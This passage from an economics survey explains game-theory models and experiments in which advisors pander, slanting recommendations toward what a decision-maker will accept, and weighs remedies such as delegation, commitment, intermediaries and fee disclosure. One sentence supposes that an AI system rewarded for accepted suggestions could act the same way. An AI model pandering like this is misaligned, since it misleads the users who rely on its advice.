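All these models involve a single decision. *Essays on Communication in Game Theory* (Honryo 2012) studies a repeated version, in which a new advisor and a new decision-maker face the same two kinds of project each period, as in annual academic hiring. A project's value depends on the lasting quality of its kind, which is either high or low, and on luck specific to that period. The advisor sees the current projects' values, while the decision-maker sees only what her predecessors chose.

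The two kinds look identical at the start, so the first advisor can rank truthfully. If his recommendation leads the first decision-maker to choose a project of kind one, the second has some reason to think that kind one is better. After a run of such choices, the kinds may look different enough for advisors to start pandering. The record of past choices creates this asymmetry, even without published rankings or reviews.

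The long-run outcome depends partly on luck in the early years. If both kinds have the same lasting quality, honest advice may continue forever under some conditions on the outside option and the starting beliefs. Decision-makers then see the two kinds win about equally often, but never learn whether both are good or both are poor. If the qualities differ, honest advice must eventually stop. If a pandering equilibrium would still exist once decision-makers knew which kind was better, permanent pandering may follow, and they slowly learn which it is.

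Honryo shows that the advice also has some chance of collapsing whatever the true qualities are, even if both are high. This is because the advisor compares values by their ratio. Suppose he names the worse-looking project only if it is at least 25% better, and each year's luck is equally likely to add anything from 0 to 1. If both lasting qualities are zero, he names the worse-looking project 40% of the time. If both are 0.5, he names it only about 31% of the time, because the same amount of luck makes a smaller proportional difference.

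Each time an advisor recommends the worse-looking project, later decision-makers become slightly more inclined to think that both kinds are poor. Even if his decision-maker refused, they can infer which project he recommended, because she would have accepted the other one. After enough of these recommendations, decision-makers may ignore their advisors and always take the outside option. Those who come later then see only further refusals and learn nothing new from them, so a mistaken belief that both kinds are poor is never corrected.

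## What the decision-maker gains or loses, and what she can do about it

Whether pandering helps or hurts the decision-maker depends on what she would have instead. The table below compares the arrangements in the example where project one is worth 1 or 7, project two is worth 4 or 6, and the outside option is worth 5.2. The middle columns give her average payoff in each case.

| Arrangement | Project one worth 7 (half of all decisions) | Case (1, 4) | Case (1, 6) | Her average | Advisor's average |
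|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 | 0 |
| Pandering equilibrium | 7 | 3.6 | 5.4 | 5.75 | 4.125 |
| Delegation | 7 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Committed acceptance rule | 7 | 4.9 | 5.4 | 6.075 | 4.125 |
| Enforced truthful ranking | 7 | 5.2 | 5.2 | 6.1 | 3.5 |
| Full information | 7 | 5.2 | 6 | 6.3 | 5 |

The decision-maker takes the outside option if she has no advice, and picks the best of the two projects and the outside option if she has full information. Under delegation, the advisor decides and she commits in advance not to overrule him. He always picks the better project, even in case (1, 4), where she would prefer the outside option, which is worth 5.2 to her.

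Under enforced truthful ranking, the advisor must name the better project, but the decision-maker can respond as she likes. In the worked example, she approves project one when the advisor names it and refuses project two when the advisor names that, so she gets 7 half the time and 5.2 the other half.

The committed rule needs more explanation. Che and colleagues suppose that the decision-maker can bind herself in advance to approve project one always and project two a quarter of the time. These are the same probabilities as in the pandering equilibrium, but her approval no longer depends on what she believes, so the advisor can name project two every time in case (1, 4). He is still indifferent between the two projects there, and if she approved project two slightly more than a quarter of the time, he would strictly prefer to be honest. Her average payoff is

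3.5 + 0.5 · (0.25 · 5 + 0.75 · b0) = 4.125 + 0.375 · b0.

When b0 is 5.2, the rule's payoff is 6.075 by the formula. Che and colleagues report 6.6, but the formula gives that figure only when b0 is also 6.6, and the decision-maker would then do equally well by ignoring the advisor and taking the outside option.

The rule gives her 0.025 less than enforced truthful ranking. To get honesty without compelling it, in one decision out of eight she accepts a project that she expects to be worth 5 when she could have had 5.2.

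### Pandering never beats an honest ranking

The decision-maker can't do better in the pandering equilibrium than she would if her advisor had to rank the options truthfully.

1. Refusing project two gains her nothing on average, because she expects exactly b0 from it. Her payoff therefore equals the average value of the project that the advisor names.
2. The project he names is never worth more than the better of the two, and when he panders it is sometimes worth less. Her payoff is therefore below the average value of the better project, E[max{b1, b2}].
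3. If he had to rank truthfully, she could get E[max{b1, b2}] by approving everything. She may do better still by refusing some recommendations.

In the example, the three amounts are 5.75, 6 and 6.1. If the values are exponentially distributed with means of 3 and 2, and the outside option is worth 3.4, the amounts are 3.75, 3.80 and 3.88.

Even when the advisor panders, the decision-maker does at least as well in any equilibrium as she would without advice, because she can ignore what she hears. The benefit of advice shrinks as the outside option improves. In the example, it falls from 1 when b0 is 5 to 0 when b0 is 5.5.

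### Why the advisor won't tie his own hands

Although pandering hurts both sides, the advisor would do worse if he promised to rank truthfully. The decision-maker would then approve project one and refuse project two, so the advisor would get 7 half the time and nothing otherwise, an average of 3.5. In the pandering equilibrium he averages 4.125.

The advisor is at least as well off pandering as promising honesty, whatever the projects turn out to be worth. Either way, he can get project one approved whenever he wants, but pandering also gives him some chance of getting project two approved. So a rule against pandering, such as a requirement to publish an audited ranking, would benefit the decision-maker at the advisor's expense.

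A promise to reveal the actual values, by contrast, would give the advisor 5 on average in the example, because the decision-maker would approve project two whenever it was worth 6. But Che and colleagues point out that whether he does better with full disclosure than with pandering depends on the numbers. If project one's low value were 3 instead of 1, the pandering equilibrium would give him 5.375 and full disclosure would still give him 5.

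### Letting the advisor decide

Apart from full information, delegation is the only arrangement in the table that gives both sides more than the pandering equilibrium does. Che and colleagues' Theorem 5 generalizes this result for the decision-maker. If the projects are strongly ordered and communication has any influence, she does at least as well by delegating as in any equilibrium where she listens and then decides, and strictly better if the best such equilibrium involves pandering.

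This follows from the proof above. In the pandering equilibrium, the decision-maker would lose nothing on average by approving every recommendation. Delegation commits her to doing that, so the advisor no longer fears a refusal and stops misranking the options.

Delegation also helps after advice has broken down, which happens in the example once b0 exceeds 5.5. The decision-maker should take the outside option without consulting the advisor only when it is worth more than E[max{b1, b2}].

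Che and colleagues conclude that the decision-maker should first collect everything she can verify, such as CVs and publication lists, and then either hand the choice to the advisor or take the outside option. She does not need his unverifiable opinions. They see this as a reason for unconditional budgets and for investment funds that require clients to commit their money for a fixed period.

The decision-maker's commitment to accept the advisor's choice is hard to keep. When he picks project two, she expects it to be worth 5 and would rather take her alternative, worth 5.2. If he thinks she might overrule him, he has a reason to pander again. A contract or a transfer of ownership can bind her, but a dean's promise to respect the department's choice may not.

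In their online appendix, Che and colleagues show that a decision-maker whose outside option, b0, is private delegates in exactly the same circumstances as when the advisor knows b0, namely whenever b0 is at most E[max{b1, b2}]. Keeping the decision when b0 is fairly good would let her accept project one and refuse project two, but it would also reveal that b0 is good, and the advisor would pander more.

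### When delegation wins only for small conflicts

The usual case for delegation is more limited. In *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, Dessein (2002) found that a decision-maker should delegate to a better-informed advisor only if their conflict of interest isn't too large relative to her uncertainty. He also found that keeping a veto typically hurts her unless the conflict is extreme.

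The difference comes from what the advisor and the decision-maker disagree about. In the Crawford and Sobel model, which Dessein's analysis builds on, every decision the advisor makes differs from the decision-maker's ideal by the amount of his bias.

In the earlier example, quality lies between 0 and 1 and the bias is 1/10. If the decision-maker's loss is the square of her error, her average loss is 0.01 when she delegates, about 0.031 when she listens to the advisor, and 0.083 when she decides alone. With a bias of 0.3, her average loss from delegating rises to 0.09, which is worse than deciding alone.

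In Che and colleagues' model, the advisor chooses between the projects exactly as the decision-maker would. By delegating, she gives up only the chance to take the outside option, and where communication has influence, that chance is worth nothing to her on average. Delegation's only other effect is to improve the ranking of the projects.

Delegation may also make no difference. *Accept or Reject* shows that in a yes-or-no decision, if the decision-maker has no information of her own, informative cheap talk leads to the same outcome as delegating the decision.

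### The assumption behind the case for delegation

Theorem 5 assumes that the advisor ranks the projects as the decision-maker does. If the advisor is a seller who earns a larger margin on one product, letting him choose also lets him favor that product.

The exponential example shows how much disagreement delegation can survive. Let the projects again average 3 and 2, with an outside option of 3.4, and let a again be the number that multiplies the advisor's benefit from project one. Listening to him still gives the decision-maker 3.75 for any a up to about 1.56, but the payoff from delegation changes with his tastes:

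| Advisor's taste for project one, a | Her payoff from listening | Her payoff from delegating |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 3.75 | 3.79 |
| 1.0 | 3.75 | 3.80 |
| 0.8 | 3.75 | 3.79 |
| 0.67 | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| 0.5 | 3.75 | 3.65 |

The decision-maker does better by delegating until the advisor overvalues project two, the less impressive-looking one, by about half. Beyond that, she does better by keeping the decision herself, because the advisor's fear of refusal restrains his preference for project two, and delegation would remove that fear.

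Delegation can also fail if the advisor is too fond of project one. When a exceeds about 4.3 in this example, the decision-maker starts to doubt his recommendations of project one, so he panders toward project two, which partly corrects his bias. When a is 5, she gets 3.44 by listening to him and 3.40 by delegating, which is what the outside option gives her.

If the projects look identical to the decision-maker and the only conflict is the advisor's preference for one of them, she should never delegate the choice to him when he would otherwise pander. Che and colleagues conclude in their working paper that unrestricted delegation is best only if the disagreement over the projects is small relative to the visible differences between them. A decision-maker therefore needs to know why the advice is distorted before she gives up control, because an advisor who slants his recommendation toward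 what she will accept may have no favorite, or may favor a project she would regret choosing.

### The best rule still allows some pandering

If the advisor does share her ranking, a decision-maker who can commit to any rule can do slightly better than delegate. Che and colleagues' Theorem 4 covers rules that fix in advance how often she will approve each project. When the best equilibrium without commitment involves pandering, her probability of approving project two under the best rule is higher than in that equilibrium, but still below one.

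To see why, suppose she starts from full delegation and occasionally refuses project two. She gains from each refusal because, under honest advice, project two is worth less to her than the outside option. The refusals also make the advisor misrank the projects, but at first only when the two are almost equally good, so she loses almost nothing from these mistakes. A few refusals are therefore worthwhile. In the pandering equilibrium, however, she would gain by approving project two slightly more often. She expects exactly b0 from it there, so she loses almost nothing from the extra approvals, and the advisor ranks the projects better.

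With averages of 3 and 2 and an outside option of 3.4, the best rule has the decision-maker approve project two about 93% of the time when the advisor recommends it, compared with 64% in equilibrium. The advisor then recommends project two only when it is at least 8% better. This gives her 3.803, hardly more than the 3.800 she gets from delegation. If the outside option is worth 3.6, the best rule gives her 3.811, delegation still gives her 3.800, and listening without commitment gives her only 3.60. In this example, nearly all the benefit comes from being able to commit at all, rather than from fine-tuning the rule.

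The committed rule in the 1-or-7 example involved no pandering because each project had only two possible values. The decision-maker could refuse project two quite often before the advisor had any reason to misrank the projects. When values vary continuously, some pairs of values are always close enough that any difference in approval rates changes his recommendation.

A more elaborate procedure, such as asking the advisor for scores or sometimes drawing lots between the projects, can't do better if the two sides can't use payments and a mild technical condition holds (Theorem 6). Only the ratio of the projects' values affects which lottery over them the advisor prefers, so no procedure can give him a reason to reveal how large the values are.

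The ban on payments matters because without it the dean could make the department give up b0 from its own budget for every hire. The department would then have exactly her interests, and she could trust everything it told her.

### Deciding through an intermediary

Few people could credibly promise to approve a proposal 93% of the time. Che and colleagues show that the decision-maker can get the same result as that promise by handing the decision to an intermediary who cares about the outside option more than the advisor does but less than she does. The intermediary hears the advice and then decides, without having committed to anything beforehand.

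In the exponential example, the right intermediary values the outside option at about 3.24, while the decision-maker values it at 3.4. He is slightly easier to persuade, so the advisor panders less to him. At a university, he might be an associate dean who feels only some of the dean's budget pressure. The dean has to let him decide, because if she reviews his decisions, the advisor has to persuade her again.

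Dessein also found cases in which an intermediary should decide. *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy* instead studies a minister who keeps the decision and hears a junior official's advice through a senior one. If the senior official's bias runs opposite to the junior's, he may filter the information in a way that makes the junior more willing to tell the truth. The paper finds that the minister then does better by listening than by delegating for some levels of conflict, which reverses Dessein's conclusion.

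### Giving up the outside option

A decision-maker who can't promise to accept the advisor's choice can sometimes gain by making her outside option worse, which removes her reason to refuse. Che and colleagues call this "burning ships". In the 1-or-7 example, if she lowers the value of her outside option from 5.2 to 5, she will approve either project under a truthful ranking. Her payoff then rises from 5.75 to 6, so the change is worth up to 0.25 to her.

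The advisor has to see that the option is gone, or he will keep pandering. A buyer who cancels her talks with every other supplier gains nothing if the remaining supplier thinks she is bluffing. She also needs to be confident that he shares her ranking, for the same reason as with delegation.

The same reasoning applies to improving the outside option. If this costs money and the advisor can see the result, the decision-maker should either spend nothing on it or make the option so good that she will always take it. A moderately good outside option costs money and makes the advice worse.

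### Choosing not to know

Pandering arises because the decision-maker can see differences between the projects, so she may be better off not seeing them. Suppose one of two projects has an exponentially distributed value averaging 3 and the other has one averaging 2, but she doesn't know which is which. The advisor, who knows the actual values, names the better project. Whichever project he names, she expects it to be worth 3.8, so she approves it whenever her outside option is worth less than that, and he has no reason to pander.

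If she learns which project has the higher average, the earlier example applies. She then gets 3.69 instead of 3.80 when her outside option is worth 3.5. When it is worth 3.7, she ignores the advisor and takes the outside option.

Che and colleagues prove that when two projects look alike beforehand, information only about how they compare with each other never helps the decision-maker, provided it doesn't change what she expects from the better of the two. Over some range of outside options, it harms her. Information about how the projects compare with the outside option can help. For example, a dean might gain from learning that this year's candidates are unusually strong, because that is relevant to whether to hire anyone.

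Real information, such as a candidate's publication list, usually both sets her apart from her rival and gives some idea whether she is worth hiring, so the theorem doesn't justify throwing it away. Ignorance also has to be credible, and once the dean has seen the list, the department won't believe her if she promises to disregard it. If she can delegate the decision to the department, the problem disappears, because the department no longer has to cater to her impressions.

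### Limiting how much she can approve

Companies often give their divisions fixed budgets, and universities give departments a fixed number of posts. Che and colleagues show how pandering can justify these fixed limits, even though adjusting them to the quality of the proposals would seem better.

Suppose the dean has two posts, can hire both candidates, and values each empty post at 3.6. Candidate one is equally likely to be worth anything from 3 to 9 to her, and candidate two anything from 0 to 6. Suppose also that the department ranked them truthfully. If it put candidate one ahead, she would expect about 6.3 from candidate one and 2.7 from candidate two, so she would hire only candidate one. If it put candidate two ahead, she would expect 5 from candidate two and 4 from candidate one, so she would hire both.

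The department wants both candidates hired, so it would always rank candidate two first. The dean would then learn nothing from the ranking and hire only candidate one. If she commits to making at most one hire, the department cannot get both, so it ranks them honestly. Her average payoff rises from 9.6 to about 9.7, including the value of the empty post.

### Adding more advisors

Che and colleagues suspect that asking several people for advice, an obvious remedy, may make pandering worse when each advisor promotes his own projects. Each advisor then competes with the others' projects, which affects him much as a better outside option would, and a better outside option increases pandering. They suggest that the decision-maker may even gain from limiting the number of competitors. They leave this conjecture for future work.

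In *Competitive cheap talk*, Li, Rantakari and Yang (2016) analyzed a related case in which two advisors each know the return on one project. Each is biased toward his own project but also shares some interests with the decision-maker. When they report at the same time, each can credibly say only roughly how good his project is. The decision-maker's payoff depends on the total bias and how unequally it is divided between the advisors.

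Their model doesn't settle the conjecture, because it requires the decision-maker to choose one of the two projects. An advisor may lose to his rival, but there is no risk that she will reject both projects.

### Choosing an advisor who disagrees

So far the advisor has known the projects' values without doing any work. If he has to investigate them, the decision-maker also has to give him a reason to make the effort, and the case for delegation weakens.

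Che and Kartik (2009), in *Opinions as Incentives*, studied an advisor who wants the same outcomes as the decision-maker but starts with a different belief about the facts. He expects that evidence will, on average, bring her closer to his view, so he has a reason to look for it. He also has a motive to "avoid prejudice". If he brings her no evidence, she may suspect that he is hiding something unfavorable and decide accordingly. Investigating more makes him less likely to have nothing to show her.

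But an advisor whose opinion is further from the decision-maker's also conceals more of what he finds. Che and Kartik conclude that she should still choose someone who disagrees with her somewhat, if she has a wide range of advisors to choose from. She should also keep the decision herself, because an advisor who can impose his view has less reason to gather evidence for it. This is nearly the opposite of the advice in *Pandering to Persuade*, where the advisor needs no effort to become informed and the only problem is getting him to report what he knows.

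Evans and Reiche (2023), in *When Is a Contrarian Adviser Optimal?*, compared a contrarian advisor, whose bias runs against the decision the decision-maker would make without advice, with a conformist, whose bias favors it. If the advisor is fully informed or can easily acquire detailed information, which type is better for her depends on her uncertainty. For symmetric distributions, the conformist is better when values near the middle are the most likely, and the contrarian is better when the likely values form two separate clusters.

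If the advisor can get only coarse information, the contrarian is better because he acquires more of it on average. He also has less incentive to hide unfavorable evidence when the decision-maker can verify what he shows her. So a board that wants someone to investigate a proposal it already likes has good reason to ask a skeptic, particularly if he has to produce documents. But if the skeptic already knows the answer and can offer only his word, his skepticism may make his advice less useful.

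## Advisors who gain only from being followed: a model and a laboratory test

Che and colleagues assume that the advisor would rather see the better option chosen, but some advisors don't care which option is chosen. A shop assistant who earns the same commission on every phone may want only a sale, and an AI system rewarded whenever a user accepts its suggestion could be similar. Unlike an advisor who shares the decision-maker's ranking, the shop assistant loses nothing by recommending the worse phone, so only the customer's suspicion can deter him.

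### Every message has to pay the same

Suppose the advisor's payoff depends only on what the decision-maker does. If one message gave him a higher payoff than another, he would send it whatever he knew, and she would learn nothing from it. So if his advice is informative, every message he sends must give him the same payoff. Chakraborty and Harbaugh prove that an advisor who knows about at least two things can always find such messages, however lopsided his interests are, provided the decision-maker knows those interests.

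Their example is a news network that knows how serious two political scandals are. It gains viewers if the audience thinks either scandal is serious, but it gains four times as much from the first. Each scandal's seriousness is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, so the audience starts with an estimate of 0.5 for both. In equilibrium, playing up the first scandal raises its estimate only to 0.56 and lowers the second's to 0.26. Playing up the second raises its estimate to 0.74 and lowers the first's to 0.44. Four times the first estimate plus the second is 2.5 either way, so the network has no reason to misreport.

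To keep this balance, the network has to act against its own interest. If the scandals score 0.9 and 0.7, it emphasizes the second, even though the first is worse.

The network gains nothing from its reports on average, because silence would also give it 2.5. A seller whose customer may leave without buying does gain from her reports, as in the earlier example with two products. Both messages give her the same payoff, so she does better than if she had stayed silent, regardless of what the products are worth.

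Lipnowski and Ravid (2020), in *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives*, studied advisors with known, fixed motives more generally, and found that they gain credibility by making their self-serving messages less informative. An earlier version (Lipnowski and Ravid, 2017) gives the example of a think tank advising a lawmaker on two reforms, exactly one of which is good. The think tank gets 2 if he passes the second reform, 1 if he passes the first and 0 if he passes neither. He passes a reform only if he is at least 75% sure that it is the good one. If he trusted the think tank to be honest, he would pass whatever it named, so it would always name the second. In equilibrium, it names the second reform whenever that one is good and also a third of the time when it isn't. When it names the second, the lawmaker is exactly 75% sure that reform is good and passes it half the time. When it names the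 first, he always passes it, so the think tank averages 1 whichever reform it names. If it could commit to the same reporting policy, he could pass the second reform every time it was named, and the think tank would average 5/3.

### One good option and one worthless one

Chung and Harbaugh, in *Biased Recommendations from Biased and Unbiased Experts*, modeled this kind of advice as a simple game that people can play in a laboratory. There are two options, A and B. One is good and the other is worthless. Each is equally likely to be the good one, and only the advisor knows which it is. The good option is worth vA to the decision-maker if it is A, and vB if it is B. She can instead take an outside option, which is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 1, and only she knows its value. The advisor earns a fee of fA if she takes A, fB if she takes B, and nothing if she takes the outside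 option.

If the decision-maker expects a recommended option to be worth 0.7, she takes it whenever her outside option is worth less than 0.7, which happens 70% of the time. The probability that she accepts a recommendation therefore equals her estimate of the option's value.

Suppose the advisor names A whenever it is good, and also names it with probability L when B is good. In 100 decisions, he names A in the 50 where it is good and in 50·L of the others. So when he names A, it is good with probability 1/(1 + L). He names B only when B is good. Her acceptance probabilities are

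qA = vA/(1 + L) and qB = vB.

Both messages must pay him the same, so fA·qA = fB·qB, which gives

L = (fA·vA)/(fB·vB) − 1.

If the fees and the values are both equal, L is zero and the advisor is honest. Suppose instead that the fees are equal but a good A is worth 1 to the decision-maker and a good B only 0.8. If she trusted him completely, she would accept A every time and B 80% of the time, so he would always name A. But false recommendations of A lower her estimate of A's value when he recommends it. Once he names A in a quarter of the cases where B is good, she accepts A only 80% of the time too, and he gains nothing by lying more.

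If a good B is worth only 0.5, L rises to 1. The advisor always names A, and the decision-maker values A at 0.5, as she would without advice. Her discounting removes any gain from lying, but the advice is now worthless. If a good B were worth less than 0.5, the formula would put L above 1, so this simple equilibrium would no longer exist.

Both the advisor and the decision-maker would do better with honest advice. She would accept A every time he recommended it and B half the time, so he would earn his fee in 75% of decisions instead of 50%, and her average payoff would be about 0.81 instead of 0.63. Unlike the advisor in the 1-or-7 example, this one would gain by promising honesty, because the decision-maker's outside option is sometimes poor enough for her to accept B, and every false recommendation of A makes her less willing to accept A.

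She could also gain by hiding her tastes. If the advisor didn't know which option she valued at 1 and which at 0.5, an honest recommendation of either would have a 75% chance of success, and he would have no reason to lie. But Habibi (2022), in *Communicating Preferences to Get Better Recommendations*, shows that a buyer can benefit from telling a seller about her preferences when the goods have several attributes.

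### What aversion to lying changes

An advisor who earns the same from both messages has no reason to tell the truth, the weakness Wolitzky pointed out in models of this type. Chung and Harbaugh address this by assuming that advisors dislike lying, some more than others. Each advisor knows how strongly he dislikes lying, but the decision-maker knows only how this dislike varies across advisors. An advisor lies if his expected gain outweighs his dislike of lying.

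Suppose again that a good A is worth 1, a good B is worth 0.5, and the fees are equal. If the cost of lying is equally likely to be anything from zero to half the fee, advisors falsely recommend A in about 41% of the cases where B is good, instead of 100%. The decision-maker then accepts A about 71% of the time. If the cost ranges from zero to a tenth of the fee, advisors lie in about 74% of those cases, and she accepts A about 57% of the time.

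Honest advisors make recommendations of A believable, which benefits less scrupulous advisors. Aversion to lying also eliminates babbling, because an advisor who can't gain by lying now strictly prefers to tell the truth. It doesn't change which way advisors lie. Chung and Harbaugh show that making B less valuable to the decision-maker increases false recommendations of A however aversion to lying varies among advisors, so they could test this prediction without knowing how much their subjects disliked lying.

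In an experiment by de Haan, Offerman and Sloof (2011), senders could use free messages, spend money to make themselves credible, or do both. A model with a cost of lying fitted the data best, which is a good reason to include such costs.

### When the decision-maker suspects a bias

The formula for L also covers an advisor who earns more from one option. If A and B are equally valuable but A pays him twice as much, L is again 1, so his advice is worthless if he has no aversion to lying.

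An advisor who earns the same fee from A and B can be worse off if the decision-maker merely suspects that he earns more from A. She then doubts him when he recommends A, so he can win her approval more easily by naming B, even when A is good. Suppose one advisor in five has a strong bias toward A and always names it. The other four earn the same fee either way, and in equilibrium they falsely name B in a quarter of the cases where A is good. Either recommendation is then right 80% of the time.

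If half of all advisors may be biased and the unbiased ones are honest, a recommendation of B is always right, but a recommendation of A is right only two-thirds of the time. The unbiased advisors would therefore start recommending B even when A is good. If they did so in half of those cases, recommendations of B would be right two-thirds of the time, but recommendations of A would be right only 60% of the time, because fewer of them would come from unbiased advisors. The unbiased advisors would still gain by recommending B more often, and if they had no aversion to lying, they would do so until neither recommendation conveyed any information.

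The idea goes back to Morris's *Political Correctness* (2001), where the advisor worries about her reputation rather than an immediate refusal. A good advisor in his model wants exactly what the decision-maker wants, while a bad one always wants a high action. The advisor sees an imperfect signal of whether the state is 0 or 1 and reports either 0 or 1. After the decision, everyone learns the true state, and the same advisor advises on a second problem.

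Suppose the decision-maker thinks the advisor is equally likely to be good or bad, signals are right three-quarters of the time, good advisors report truthfully and bad ones always report 1. If the advisor reports 1, the decision-maker's probability that she is good falls from 50% to 43% if she turns out to be right, and to 20% if she turns out to be wrong. If she reports 0, the decision-maker is certain she is good, even if she was wrong. So a good advisor who sees a 1 may report 0, only because she wants the decision-maker to listen to her next time. Morris proves that if the second decision matters enough, the first report conveys no information.

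Concern for reputation also has benefits in this model. To protect her reputation, a bad advisor may give less slanted advice, and the decision-maker may learn whom to trust. *Good Lies* (2019) adds that some misreporting can help with this learning, because an equilibrium with some lies can reveal an expert's bias as well as her ability. That information may be worth the damage to current decisions if the lies come mainly from biased experts.

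### The experiment

Chung and Harbaugh ran the game in 2011 with 80 students from undergraduate business classes at Indiana University, in four sessions of 20. In each session, ten students played consultants and ten played clients throughout. A consultant learned which of two projects was good and sent either the message "I recommend Project A" or "I recommend Project B". The client learned the value of her own alternative, which was equally likely to be anything from $0 to $10, and then chose.

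Every session went through four treatments in the same order, each lasting ten rounds. Within a treatment, each client met each consultant once, anonymously.

1. In the symmetric baseline, the good project was worth $10 to the client, and the consultant earned $8 if she took either project.
2. In the known-bias treatment, the consultant earned $10 for A and $5 for B, and the client knew it.
3. In the uncertain-bias treatment, half the consultants had the equal fees and half had the unequal ones, and the client didn't know which kind she faced.
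4. In the pandering treatment, the consultant again earned $8 for either project, but a good B was now worth only $5 to the client.

The next table gives results for the last five rounds of each treatment. The first two percentage columns show how often consultants named a project when the other one was good. The figures in brackets are the acceptance rates that would have earned a risk-neutral client the most, given how often consultants lied.

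| Treatment | Falsely named A | Falsely named B | Accepted A | Accepted B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric baseline | 11% | 10% | 81% (89%) | 76% (90%) |
| Known bias toward A | 41% | 13% | 45% (68%) | 77% (82%) |
| Uncertain bias: biased consultants | 56% | 19% | 52% (66%) | 72% (66%) |
| Uncertain bias: unbiased consultants | 13% | 51% | same clients | same clients |
| Pandering | 62% | 3% | 58% (61%) | 45% (46%) |

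In the baseline, clients took a recommended project 79% of the time. Without advice, they should have taken one of the two projects only half the time, so even consultants who cared only about their fee were persuasive.

In the pandering treatment, consultants falsely recommended the client's favored project in 62% of the cases where they could, and the other project in only 3%. Clients discounted this advice almost perfectly, although they took some rounds to become suspicious. Even so, given how often the consultants lied, a client could earn only about $6.70 per round on average with their advice, compared with $6.25 with no advice and about $8.13 with honest advice. Pandering therefore destroyed roughly three-quarters of what the advice could have been worth.

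Clients did worse when they had to judge a consultant's motives. When they knew he earned more from A, they accepted A only 45% of the time, although accepting it 68% of the time would have been best. When they were unsure whether he did, they accepted B too readily. Unbiased consultants had gradually learned to push B, falsely recommending it 51% of the time, and clients don't seem to have fully anticipated this. Chung and Harbaugh caution that their sample is too small for a firm conclusion on this point.

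The consultants' lying rates varied as much as the theory of lying costs assumes. Of the 40 consultants, seven told the profitable lie at least 80% of the time, eight told it less than 20% of the time, and the rest fell in between. Consultants whose lying rate was ten percentage points higher earned about $0.40 more.

Counting one round from each treatment, clients averaged $27.42. They would have averaged $30.06 if they had responded in the best way to the consultants' actual behavior. A client choosing sensibly without advice could expect $25, which is a fairer baseline than the $20 that Chung and Harbaugh note clients would have made by always taking their own alternative. Measured from $25, clients got about half of the benefit available from the advice they received.

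Chung and Harbaugh calculate that clients would have averaged $37.50 if consultants had never lied and clients had responded in the best way. This figure seems to leave out the client's chance to take a better alternative when the good project is worth only $5. Including it would raise the average to about $38.13. Consultants would have averaged $29.25 instead of the $22.02 they earned.

### Does disclosure help?

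The experiment gives some support for disclosing fees. Given the lying rates in the table, a client who responded optimally could earn about $7.15 per round without knowing the consultant's fees, and about $8.35 if she knew them and faced the two kinds of consultant equally often. Part of this gap may reflect practice, since the biased consultants had already spent ten rounds learning to push A.

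Other research is less encouraging about disclosure. An earlier version of the paper, Chung and Harbaugh (2017), cites an experiment by Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) in which people didn't allow enough for disclosed biases, and disclosure could make advisors feel freer to exaggerate. It also cites a theoretical result by Li and Madarász (2008) that disclosure often reduces communication when the decision-maker chooses from a continuous range, as in Crawford and Sobel's model. In a model by Inderst and Ottaviani (2012), disclosure leads firms to pay lower commissions, but the commissions may then favor the producer with higher costs.

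Disclosure can't remove pandering. In the pandering treatment, clients knew that the consultants earned equal fees, yet these consultants lied in favor of A more often than consultants with a known bias did.

### How far to trust the result

Students in the same session learned from one another, so Chung and Harbaugh treated each session as a single observation, which left only four. Even if all four sessions show an effect in the same direction, the signed-rank test they used can't give a p-value below 1/16, or 0.0625, so it can't reach the usual 5% threshold. They also report t-tests that do reach it, but these assume normality, which they admit doesn't hold.

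I still find the evidence on the consultants convincing because the differences are large. The rate of false recommendations of A was between 46% and 70% in every session of the pandering treatment, and between 7% and 14% in every session of the baseline. The evidence on acceptance is weaker. Clients became less willing to accept A in all four sessions, but in one session their willingness to accept B rose from 39% to 62%, even though it was now worth half as much.

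The fixed order of the treatments is a bigger problem. The consultants had already played 30 rounds before the pandering treatment, 20 of them in treatments where lying could benefit them. Those who had been unbiased in the third treatment, and had learned there that lying could win acceptance, lied more in the fourth. The results remain significant without them, but practice may well have inflated the 62% rate. Practice doesn't easily explain the direction of the lies, since half of the consultants had just been learning to push B. Running the pandering treatment first would show how much the order mattered.

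The two fixed messages left consultants no way to hedge, which might also have encouraged lying. *Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games* tested a similar worry about other cheap-talk experiments by letting senders write free text. Senders still exaggerated as usual, although text messages made outcomes more efficient.

No direct replication of Chung and Harbaugh's experiment seems to exist. Leong and colleagues' later experiment, described above, also found pandering toward the conditionally better-looking option. Ballyk's *Strategic Communication Under Perceived Misalignment of Interests* (2025), the closest recent work on advisors who face suspicion, suggests that people often fail to pander even when pandering would help everyone.

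In Ballyk's game, a seed lies in one of three pots in a row, and the decision-maker wants to turn on the sprinkler nearest to it. She earns $16 if she picks the right sprinkler, $13 if she is off by one pot and $10 if she is off by two. The first sprinkler is her default. An advisor who knows where the seed is, and earns the same as she does, may recommend another. But two-thirds of the time the recommendation she receives comes from a computer that always names the third sprinkler, so she has good reason to reject a recommendation of the third sprinkler.

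When the seed is in the third pot, honest advice therefore usually leaves her with the default and $10. If the advisor instead names the second sprinkler, she will usually accept and get $13. This is pandering, and it leaves both of them better off than honest advice she would refuse.

Only 21% of advisors followed this strategy in the first round, while 63% told the truth. After 20 rounds of feedback on how decision-makers responded, still only 45% pandered. Yet when Ballyk let advisors choose a separate recommendation for each way the decision-maker might respond, 78% chose the second sprinkler for a decision-maker who would reject the third. So most of them had held back because they hadn't thought about what the decision-maker would do with their advice, not because they disliked lying. Ballyk occasionally asked a separate group of advisors to predict how decision-makers would respond,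 and this group pandered more often.

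## Insurance agents, investment advisers and doctors who follow the client's lead

Insurance agents, financial advisors and doctors have years to learn what clients will accept, whereas the students in these laboratory games had a few dozen rounds at most. The professionals' advice is harder to judge because an outsider seldom knows whether a client who got what he asked for also needed it. Researchers get around this with audits, in which trained people pose as clients, describe a need that the researchers chose, and write down the advice.

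Anagol, Cole and Sarkar (2017) audited life insurance agents in India for *Understanding the Advice of Commissions-Motivated Agents*. Their earlier draft (2013) gives the results for each type of customer.

### Term and whole life insurance

Term insurance pays out only if the customer dies within a fixed period. Whole life insurance also builds up savings, which the customer gets back if he survives, and it costs far more. A 35-year-old man who wanted cover of 500,000 rupees (then about $10,000) from the state-owned market leader could buy a policy with savings for 25,186 rupees a year for 16 years, or term insurance for 2,767 rupees a year for 25 years. If he bought term insurance, put the difference into government savings certificates paying 8%, and lived to 60, he would have about 1.32 million rupees, compared with 878,000 from the policy with savings. His family would also have had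 more protection in every year until then.

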